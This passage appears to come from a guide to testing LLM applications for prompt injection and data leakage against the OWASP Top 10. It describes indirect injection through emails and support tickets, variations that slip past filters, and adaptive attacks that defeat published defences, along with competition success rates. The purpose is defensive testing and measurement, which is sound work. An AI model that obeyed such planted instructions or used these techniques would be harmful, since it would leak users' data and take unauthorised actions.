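The published results partly fit this explanation. Misinformation and disclosure describe harm, and both did well on incidents. Unbounded consumption also describes harm, but Help Net Security attributes its four-place rise to the voters. Excessive agency also did well on incidents, although the diagram puts it in the middle ring. The discarded records could add to the problem if vague reports describe manipulated behaviour more often than they describe ordinary software flaws.

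OWASP could test this explanation with its existing data. Reviewers could reread a random sample of 600 records and note separately how each incident began and what harm it caused. If 90 began with manipulated input but the classifiers had filed only 12 under prompt injection, classification would account for most of the gap. Testing the defence explanation would require private data, such as companies' counts of injection attempts they blocked and of those that got through without causing harm.

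Until somebody does that work, a team should not use the low public count to justify either dropping injection tests or ranking injection first. Supporters of any neglected entry could also argue that its incidents are rare because defences are good. The better reason to test for injection is that a language model receives instructions and untrusted text in the same stream.

### Misinformation and disclosure

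Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in the final ranking.

OWASP's explanation is that wrong answers now do more damage because software acts on them. In Invicti's example, an assistant reviewing a company's code invents a serious flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. On this view, voters underestimate misinformation because they still think of a chatbot whose mistakes a person can ignore.

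Another possibility is that the vote and the databases measured different things. Security specialists may regard an invented answer as a quality problem for somebody else to fix, particularly when there is no attacker. People who record AI harms have no reason to make that distinction. A wrong answer is also easy to document, because the recipient can save a copy and complain. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, similarly says that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm.

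A security team could miss a serious problem by testing only for attacks. For example, the shop's assistant might tell a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when the limit is 30. To catch this, the shop would ask ordinary questions and compare the answers with its help pages. It would then try to cause the same error deliberately. In release 1.1, where the assistant can send emails, the shop would also check whether the assistant could email a wrong answer before anyone on the staff sees it.

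The vote largely matched the incidents for sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine says such disclosure typically happens when users accidentally enter confidential data that later appears in other people's sessions. The shop could test for this without any injection by entering a made-up order number in one session and looking for it in another.

The agreement between the practitioner vote and the incident count gives some reassurance that disclosure deserves attention, but the two measures are not entirely independent. Practitioners read about the same public incidents that OWASP counted, so a well-known case could influence both. Sources also differ slightly on where the measures agree most. Invicti calls disclosure the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree, while Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in an OWASP announcement (2026) that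 the agreement is clearest for excessive agency.

### Using the ranking for one system

A threat's rank combines judgements about many different systems. If misuse of tools would be disastrous in one application out of ten and impossible in the other nine, a middle rank would mislead testers of all ten.

A team that tested only the first five entries on release 1.0 of the shop's assistant would miss three threats it could test itself: a customer running up the bill, wrong answers about refunds, and disclosure of the refund limits in the system prompt. Those fall under entries six, seven and eight. Of the first five, prompt injection and disclosure apply, at least in part. Excessive agency ranks third, but the assistant has no tools. For supply chain and model poisoning, which rank fourth and fifth, the shop mostly has to examine its supplier's evidence.

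The shop had good reason to exclude improper output handling for release 1.0, but the threat became relevant when release 1.1 added an email tool. That same year, OWASP moved it from fifth place to tenth, the last on its list.

OWASP also widened that entry when it lowered its rank. According to Invicti, the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in a model's output, which is how EchoLeak could send data out. Patel attributes the lower rank to greater urgency elsewhere on the list, not to any improvement in safety. Cutting output tests because of the lower rank would be the mistake he warns against.

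The ranking is more useful to someone who doesn't yet have a particular system in mind. A training manager could use it to decide which subjects to teach first, and a company with 40 assistants could use it to choose threats to discuss at its first planning meeting. A team testing a particular release can treat the ten entries as an unordered checklist and set its own priorities based on the system's permissions, data and users.

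The document's general advice may matter more to testers than its ranking. The project's leaders tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone fools it. A team that follows this advice will spend less time counting the attacks a model refuses and more time checking what the model can reach after an attack succeeds, as the shop does when it checks that its email tool rejects other addresses.

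Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that such limits are enough. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates new behaviour on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and he prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, answers that permissions can be fixed and predictable even when a model is not. Hayes has the better argument for the email tool, where a simple rule covers every possible message. Maccherone's concern applies more to an agent that needs broad permissions to do its job, because it can still cause harm through permitted actions.

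### When the edition changes

A new edition can give a team reason to add tests even if its system has not changed. The clearest example is the change from system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure. The old entry covered the standing instructions that an application gives its model. The new one also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions, policy text fetched through RAG and anything else the application gives the model without showing it to the user.

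For release 1.1, testers following the 2025 edition would try to extract the system prompt. Under the 2026 edition, they would also try to extract the names and settings of the order-lookup and email tools, which could help an attacker misuse those tools. Testing for this separately would add 2,000 runs (50 attack texts, each run ten times at each of four entry points).

The new entry also changes what counts as a failure. OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover hidden text, so they should not keep passwords or other secrets there. According to SC Media, they also should not rely on it alone to enforce permissions or policy. The shop may have nothing to fix if a tester extracts a harmless instruction to be polite, but if she extracts the refund limits, it has to decide whether it can accept customers knowing them and check whether ordinary software enforces them. Invicti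 says OWASP rates the severity of such exposure from informational to critical, with the worst cases allowing an attacker to run code on a company's machines.

Changes in rank are a poor guide to changes in content. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, finds that excessive agency rose three places with little new text, while prompt injection kept its place and gained a good deal of text about agents. One addition describes an attacker who plants instructions in an issue tracker, feedback form or support ticket. When an employee asks an assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with that employee's higher permissions. This is relevant to a shop whose assistant has just started reading customers' emails, but a team that checked only the threats that had changed rank would miss it.

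Eight of the ten entry numbers also changed meaning between 2025 and 2026. "LLM07 passed" in a test report refers to system prompt leakage under the 2025 edition and misinformation under the 2026 edition. An explainer by CrowdStrike, a security company, still uses an older numbering in which LLM02 is insecure output handling, whereas the 2025 and 2026 editions use LLM02 for sensitive information disclosure. Two suppliers could therefore both report a pass on LLM02 after testing different things.

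It can be hard to tell which edition is the latest. On 5 August, Eric found the 2026 edition on OWASP's resource page, but the main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the newest, and it had not changed when he checked again a week later. Relying on commentary instead of the document is also risky. ReversingLabs swaps the places of misinformation and unbounded consumption, and Invicti calls excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, although unbounded consumption rose four places.

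A test plan should give the catalogue's name, edition and full entry title, not just the entry number. When a new edition appears, someone should compare the text of each entry with the old version and add any tests the changes require. Results from the old plan can remain valid for what the team tested, but the team cannot relabel them as covering the new edition.

The team also has to check that it is using the right list. OWASP now limits the LLM list to models that form one component of an application, as in the shop's release 1.0. Release 1.1 has tools, so the team also needs the companion list for agentic applications.

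### An experiment with two vulnerable applications

None of this shows whether catalogues help people find threats. A direct test would give a catalogue to some people and not others, then compare what they found in the same system. Researchers more often compare a person's or a program's list of threats with one written by experts. But experts disagree and overlook things, so a useful discovery can look like a mistake if the experts missed it.

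Adamov, Fucci and colleagues avoided this problem in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) by using two applications with known flaws. They counted seven vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, a deliberately insecure cloud system, and 63 in VulnBank, a deliberately insecure banking application. Ten of the 63 were in VulnBank's AI customer-support feature.

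The researchers compared two programs that list threats based on a system description. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies STRIDE, a long-established set of six threat types, including impersonation, tampering and denial of service. ThreMoLIA, which they built, uses the language model GPT-5 and retrieves material from several catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for LLM applications.

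Both programs received diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the lists of flaws. ThreMoLIA ran three times in each configuration. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat on a program's list described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application | Program and configuration | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 (57%) |
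| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, basic input | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some added documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI feature, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all of them. This is good evidence that a team needs more than a general-purpose method to examine a generative-AI system, and it is consistent with the argument for AI-specific catalogues.

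The experiment does not show how much the catalogues contributed, though. ThreMoLIA also used a language model, which may have identified these flaws from its training alone, and it received extra documentation for some runs. On VulnBank, its combined result covered 23 more vulnerabilities than Microsoft's tool, but only ten of those were in the AI feature. The other 13 were ordinary flaws. Running ThreMoLIA on the same documents with and without its AI catalogues would show how much they add.

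The combined result also took more work than a single run of Microsoft's tool. With ThreMoLIA's basic input, the totals across both applications are 53 of 70 (76%) for ThreMoLIA and 39 of 70 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. The difference is still large, but smaller than the 93% against 56% that Adamov and colleagues get with ThreMoLIA's best configuration.

For a team choosing tests, the most serious limitation is that irrelevant threats do not lower the score. A program that listed every entry in every catalogue could cover all 70 vulnerabilities without saving any time. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid without a matching flaw, which is reasonable for threat modelling, and ThreMoLIA includes a step to remove invented threats. But the shop needs to know which threats it can leave out, and this experiment did not measure that. Adamov and colleagues plan further work on precision,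 analysts' effort and time.

The result may also not carry over to other systems, because the researchers used only two applications. Both were public, so GPT-5 could have seen material about them in its training data. The researchers changed the applications' names, but the model might still have recognised the designs. An expert also had to judge whether each threat matched a vulnerability, and the researchers were evaluating their own product.

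ThreMoLIA covered 54 vulnerabilities with some added documentation and 52 with more. Each list included vulnerabilities that the other missed, and together they covered 58. A team that uses a language model to propose threats should run it more than once, with different sets of documents, and have a person compare the lists before excluding any threats.

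## What tests for prompt injection and data leakage can show

A catalogue entry such as "prompt injection" names a kind of attack. To test for it, a team has to decide which unwanted result to look for, what text to send and how that text should reach the model. Those choices largely determine how much a pass shows.

### From a catalogue entry to a test

The OWASP AI Exchange has a nine-step procedure for testing prompt injection. An example of a system to test is the shop's release 1.1, whose assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders and can send emails.

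The team starts by collecting attack texts from a public repository or a testing tool. It checks that they cover the main techniques, such as overriding instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and disguising instructions with an encoding. It then removes texts that aim only for outcomes the shop accepts, which might include making the assistant talk like a pirate.

The remaining texts are still generic, so somebody who knows the business has to tailor them. In the AI Exchange's example, a tester tries to get a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price. The shop is more concerned about a refund above its limits, or one customer's order details reaching another person's inbox. A downloaded collection is unlikely to cover either.

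Each attack text needs a way to detect success, preferably one a program can apply. One of the AI Exchange's examples asks for John's phone number and counts any series of digits in the answer as a success. That rule is easy to apply, but it would flag an order number and miss a phone number spelled out in words. For attacks that trigger actions, the guidance recommends checking the action itself. The shop can check whether its email tool sent anything to the tester's address, regardless of the assistant's reply.

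The text also has to enter the system the way an attacker's would. For release 1.1, the tester sends a real email to the support address of a test copy, so that the text passes through the same filters and processing as a customer's message. Pasting it straight into the model would skip those steps. In a RAG system, the tester puts the text in a document, imports the document through the normal process, and confirms that a search returns the text before checking whether the model obeys it. Otherwise, the test may find no successful attacks only because the model never received the text.

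Testers next vary the wording, encoding and formatting, because a filter that recognises one version may miss another. The AI Exchange warns against relying much on resistance to these variations, because tools produce them easily and such resistance mainly stops people who are just playing around. It also recommends testing long conversations separately, since a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

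The team runs every text several times, and people then judge how harmful each hit is. The test fails if the shop cannot accept that harm, given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the texts. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether an attacker can get text into the system unnoticed, which in release 1.1 takes one email. Finally, the team reruns the test regularly with an updated set of attacks.

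One finished test might look like this.

| Part of the test | Entry for release 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | Prompt injection, OWASP 2026 edition |
| Unwanted result | The assistant emails a customer's order details to somebody else |
| Attack texts | 50, each rewritten to aim for this result |
| Route | Email to the support address of a test copy, with all filters on |
| Sign of success | The email tool sends a made-up order number to an unauthorised address |
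| Repeats | Ten for each text |
| Ordinary case | A normal email about the same order gets a correct reply |

The last row matters because an assistant that never answers would pass every injection test. The AI Exchange calls this kind of check positive testing and also uses it to make sure that filters do not block too many harmless messages.

### Four tests for data leakage

A team needs at least three tests for data leakage, and a fourth if it has fine-tuned a model. The tests cover different parts of the system, so passing one is weak evidence that the system would pass the others.

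The simplest test for data leakage uses planted marker data. The tester creates a fictitious customer whose order number appears nowhere else, then logs in to a different account and tries to get the assistant to reveal that number. A program searches the assistant's replies, outgoing emails and link addresses for the number. A match is almost certainly a leak. The absence of a match is less conclusive, because the model may have split the number up, written it in words or encoded it. The program should also search for likely variants, and a person should read a sample of the replies.

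Retrieval permissions need a test that bypasses the language model. For the personnel assistant, the tester queries the search index with an ordinary employee's credentials and compares the returned passages with the files that employee may open. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the AI Exchange counts the test as failed even if the model then does not use it, because "the data has already left the trust boundary".

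When an application retrieves a salary sheet that an employee isn't allowed to see, it puts the sheet in the model's input. If a supplier hosts the model, the supplier receives the sheet too, and a copy may end up in the logs. Only the model's tendency not to repeat the salaries then keeps them from the employee, and a reworded question or an injected instruction might overcome that. A tester who used only the chat window would see a refusal and record a pass.

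Another advantage of testing the index directly is that one query can usually show whether a given account can retrieve a given document, because ordinary permission software should give the same answer every time. The AI Exchange also tells testers to delete a source document, or restrict access to it, and then check that its passages have disappeared from the index and any stored search results.

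To test whether hidden context leaks, the team puts a different marker in the system prompt, each tool description and any other text that users should not see. Testers then try to extract that text and use the markers to identify which part leaked. A person still has to judge whether that part contained anything that mattered. Leaving the markers in place at launch is simplest, since removing them would make the release slightly different from the version tested.

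The remaining test is for leakage of training data, and it applies only where the team has fine-tuned a model. The shop has not, but the company with the personnel assistant might fine-tune one on 5,000 old staff enquiries. The AI Exchange lists training data among the sources that testers should try to extract from, but gives little further guidance on this case. One workable method is to add 60 invented enquiries before training, each with a random eight-digit code, then give the trained model the beginning of each enquiry and check whether it completes the code. A blind guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so a single correct code is strong evidence of memorisation.

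This only works if the invented enquiries resemble the real ones. If a real employee's address appears in 20 enquiries, the model is more likely to memorise it than a code that appears once, so some codes should also appear 20 times.

When a leak turns up, the team needs to trace it. The AI Exchange recommends logging each retrieved passage's identifier and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator can then tell whether a sentence came from a retrieved document or the model made it up. Logging the passages themselves would create another place they could leak from.

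### What zero successes can show

If none of *n* attack attempts succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 5% after 60 attempts and 1% after 300. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success, so the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

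A low attack success rate can still matter because attackers can try again. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the rate is at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

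The shop can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. The AI Exchange recommends rate limits for each user and for the whole system, partly to slow down repeated attempts. If the assistant handled only five emails a day from any one address, an attacker whose emails each had a 1% chance of success would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day. Someone with 20 addresses could send 100 emails that day and would again have about a 63% chance, so the shop needs the overall limit too.

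The formula makes assumptions that real tests rarely meet, including that attempts are independent. The shop sends 50 texts ten times each, which makes 500 attempts and a bound of 0.6%. But if each text either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, so the shop has only 50 real trials and the bound is 6%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. Sending 250 texts twice each would take the same number of attempts and give a more reliable bound, although the shop would learn less about how consistently any one text works.

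Success rates also vary from one situation to another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. The observed rates were probably lower because some test cases fail within a few attempts while others resist almost every attack.

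The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, saw the same pattern on a much older model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the average would have reached almost 100%. This shouldn't reassure the shop, because its assistant could be one of the systems that fail within a few attempts.

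The bound also depends on how many successful attacks the detector catches. If it catches only four in five, 300 tests with no detected successes give an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.25%, compared with 1% for a perfect detector. The team can estimate the miss rate by running the detector on answers that people have already labelled.

The weakest assumption is that the test attacks represent the ones the system will face. The bound applies only to further attacks drawn at random from the same collection, but an attacker reads the assistant's reply, works out what went wrong and changes her next attempt. The shop could run 30,000 attempts with last year's texts, see none succeed, and still be vulnerable to a new text that works every time.

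### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Researchers have studied how much difference adaptation makes in two ways. They have attacked published defences with methods tuned to each one, and they have paid large numbers of people to attack working agents.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

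The gap was large for two of the defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against them, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Testing with only the fixed attacks would have made both defences look effective when they hardly worked.

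On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. But this compares one program with hundreds of people competing for prizes, which is more attention than most companies' assistants will ever get.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers advantages. They did not limit computing power, and against filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, they gave the search program the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop would not have. But attacks can still succeed without inside knowledge. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

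CAISI's experiment is smaller and easier for a company to copy. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote the attacks using some of the agent's tasks and measured them on others, so they could not simply fit the attacks to the test. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attack also worked in three other simulated workplaces that the attackers had not used for practice. The model is long out of date, but developing attacks on half the cases and reporting results on the other half still works.

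### Two large competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. The agents were built on 22 models and tested in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

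Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. These results support putting at least as much effort into testing the email route in release 1.1 as the chat window. They do not prove that indirect injection is nearly five times as dangerous everywhere, because participants chose which attacks to try and the two kinds did not always have the same goals.

The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on its denominator. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the published overall rate is 12.7% because the paper divides successes by user sessions, which can include several attempts. Both rates are legitimate, but a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that security had changed by a factor of nearly four.

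The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one try, the attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, depending on the model. With ten tries, they broke nearly all the rules for most models. The selected attacks had already worked before, so these rates apply to an attacker with a good collection rather than a beginner.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor competition that tested only indirect attacks and had stricter criteria for success. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5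 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they warn against using them as a measure of security in deployment. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. However, they had only one turn to trigger it, which made the task harder.

Other results from the same competition are more useful to a company planning its own tests. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and in none of the other 24, so the average success rate of 0.5% describes neither group well. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, also points out in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way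 round. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had broken the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

So a team with room for 50 texts should look for ones that have worked against strong models. Public collections may not contain them. The organisers published 95 successful attacks against Qwen, chosen because they did *not* work on any closed model in the study, and shared the more dangerous material only with the developers and government institutes. That was a responsible choice, but a team testing one of those closed models with the public set could expect no successful attacks. Putting *n* = 95 into the formula would give a bound of 3.2%, which would be meaningless because the attacks were selected for failing on that model.

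Successful attacks did not always work a second time, even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT families, at least half of them worked again. If an attack works half the time, one failed replay is weak evidence that a fix worked, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the fix had done nothing.

### Newer models

Developers have since released successors to the models in both competitions, and the published attack success rates have fallen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, in an indirect-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The choice of model matters, since attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse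 Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result from Anthropic's own documentation, with no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. The scenarios aren't a random sample of all browser tasks, and Anthropic both built the product and published the result. Even with a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/129, or about 2.3% of tasks. The result is good evidence of progress in that setting, but it would not justify dropping injection tests from the shop's plan, because the shop's assistant has different tools, prompts and data.

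Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show that a test result from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the model failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A customer who read only the coding result might have let the model operate a desktop without knowing about this risk.

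Measured success rates also depend on the kind of attacker. In the benchmark that Schneier cites, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports 7.03% for the same model in a coding environment against an automated attacker that adapts, and 2.09% with safeguards on. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. A supplier could truthfully quote either 0.5% or 7.03% as the single-attempt rate for this model, and a buyer who doesn't ask about the test conditions won't know what the figure measures.

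### Reporting a clean result

If a team selects only the threats that apply, a clean result supports a separate claim for each combination of threat and entry point tested. In release 1.1, the shop made 18,000 runs, and putting that total into the formula would give a bound of less than 0.02%. Nobody should quote that figure, because only 500 of the runs tested whether an email could cause a given kind of harm. Those runs used 50 texts, so the bound for that combination is between 0.6% and 6%. The threats the shop excluded have no bound, because nobody tested them.

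A clean baseline supports comparisons, for example that release 1.1 resists the standard attacks as well as release 1.0 did. It is weak evidence that the system would resist a determined attacker, because developers may have trained their models or tuned their filters on the same public texts. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If the baseline has been clean for a year, it may need harder texts.

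The 3/*n* formula does not apply to open exploration, because a tester who learns from each failure isn't sampling from a fixed pool. The report should instead describe the tester's effort and what she knew about the defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in place. A week in which testers with that knowledge find no successful attack is better evidence that the system can resist an adaptive attacker than thousands of runs of old attack texts. Even then, Nasr and colleagues write, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

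Whichever approach the team takes, the report needs enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and see its limits. The shop's entry for the email route could read:

> We tested release 1.1 for indirect prompt injection by email. The goal was to make the system send a customer's order details to an unauthorised address. We sent 50 tailored texts ten times each, with all filters on, and none succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.6% if all 500 attempts are independent and 6% if only the 50 texts are. This bound applies to attacks like these. A tester who knew how the filters worked then spent three days on the same goal without success. We did not test attachments or exchanges of several emails.

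If some attacks had succeeded, the shop would report the count as well as the percentage. Suppose 20 of 500 attempts succeeded, or 4%. If the successes were spread over 20 texts, each of those texts worked one time in ten. If they came from two texts that worked every time, anyone who found either text could reliably repeat the attack, but the average would not show this. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each malicious task, because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email and one that sends out a user's files both count as one success.

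The weight given to the injection rate should depend on how severe the harm would be. The AI Exchange cautions against dismissing a serious outcome because it was rare in testing. Restricting the email tool to the customer's own address protects the order details more than lowering the upper bound on the injection rate from 1% to 0.1%, which would take about 2,700 more attempts without a successful injection. The report should list the direct check of that restriction separately from the injection rate, because its result holds even if a new attack succeeds against the model every time.

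## What security staff are expected to know about current threats

To test release 1.1 properly, someone at the shop had to know that an image link can carry data out, that an outsider needs only one email to plant an instruction, and that sending 50 texts ten times each does not give 500 independent trials. Standards bodies have begun to write down what such a person should know, but they have written much more about staying aware of threats than about deciding which ones apply.

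### The NICE competency area

The US Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, known as the NICE Framework, gives employers and teachers a common vocabulary for cybersecurity work. NIST maintains the framework and writes its short statements of tasks, knowledge and skills. It groups these statements into work roles, which describe the work people do, and competency areas, which describe subjects they can learn.

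NIST created a competency area for AI security in March 2024 with only a title and a description. NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025) invited comments on a list of statements, and its *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) announced the finished list that December. The list has 70 knowledge statements, 31 of them new, and 20 skill statements, seven of them new. NIST reused existing statements for the other 52 (58%).

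The statements are short. A typical one from the wider framework, "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness," sets no standard, so a buyer who checks a supplier's references and an engineer who audits its software could both claim the skill. In the same release, NIST deleted "Skill in implementing countermeasures" from the framework because it was too broad.

The description of the AI security area covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, with the most benefit and the least risk. It does not mention testing a system or judging which threats apply to it. *Competency Area*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has a different and probably earlier description that starts with securing AI against cyberattacks, which is closer to a tester's job. An employer who needs someone to choose which threats to test on a particular system should say so in the job description,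 because the title "AI Security" does not guarantee that skill.

A competency area is a guide to learning, not a list of job requirements. A poster from NIST (2024) labels competency areas "learner-focused" and work roles "work-focused", and says that one area can apply to several roles, including systems testing. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, calls the contents of the AI area a "broad, basic set" of statements. NIST plans to add AI tasks to work roles separately. A recruiter who copied all 90 statements into an advertisement would be asking applicants to know the whole area without telling them what the job involves.

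NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), the current version, announces no new AI security statements, but it removed or merged several statements across the framework, so the counts of 70 and 20 may have shifted slightly. NIST lets people keep using older versions, according to its *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*. A job description that cites the framework should therefore give the version number.

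In version 2.2.0, NIST also added a role in supply-chain risk and linked each of its tasks to the knowledge and skills needed to perform it. This model is more useful for anyone hiring testers, because an employer could do the same for threat selection.

### What ETSI requires of employers

The European standard EN 304 223 puts duties on organisations rather than describing what a learner can do. Its provisions on knowledge and skills include both requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should").

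| Subject | Force | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Training programme | Shall | Includes AI security, and reviews and updates the content regularly, for example when a substantial new threat emerges |
| Role-specific content | Shall | Tailors AI security training to each person's role and responsibilities |
| Awareness of new threats | Shall | Requires all staff to keep up with the latest AI threats and vulnerabilities, and with proposed countermeasures where these exist |
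| Ways of spreading updates | Should | Uses several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters |
| Developers' training | Shall | Trains developers in secure coding and design for AI |
| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Shall | Tells system operators, so that they can include these threats in their own threat models |
| Testers' skills | Should | Uses independent testers with technical skills relevant to the system |

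The ETSI standard requires awareness from everyone and testing before deployment, but it only recommends that the testers be skilled and independent. The shop could meet the training requirements with a good course and a monthly bulletin, then have its own web developer test release 1.1.

Under the provision on roles, what each person at the shop needs to know depends on their job, which keeps the requirement for all staff from being excessive. A warehouse worker may need only a short warning not to paste customers' addresses into a public chatbot. The support manager needs to recognise a customer's message that looks like an instruction to the assistant. The tester needs to know how such instructions get past filters.

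If the shop updates its course every January, a threat that OWASP added to its list in August won't appear in the course for five months. ETSI gives a substantial new threat as an example of a reason to update the content, so an annual course is probably not enough by itself. A one-page note in August would be cheaper than a new course and might reach people in time.

A course that followed the ETSI standard's example threats too closely would teach the shop's staff about the wrong threats. In the provision on threat modelling, ETSI recommends covering data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which matter most to companies that train models. The provision omits indirect prompt injection, one of the main threats to release 1.1, although the standard's introduction mentions it.

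### What the NIST draft says about training

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. More than 6,500 people took part in its development, according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025). The profile is voluntary guidance and a preliminary draft, and NIST was still working towards the next draft in April 2026.

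Megas and colleagues want companies to frequently update and repeat training for staff in general, to keep up with AI development. Staff should know about hostile input, the limits of models, and concept drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data its model learned from. They should also know how these apply to their own setting.

People who protect AI systems should know about both ordinary cybersecurity and the AI-specific issues that apply to their organisation. This comes closest to requiring staff to judge which threats apply, but it still only calls for awareness. A tester could know that indirect prompt injection is a concern for companies whose assistants read email, yet not check whether the assistant being tested does so.

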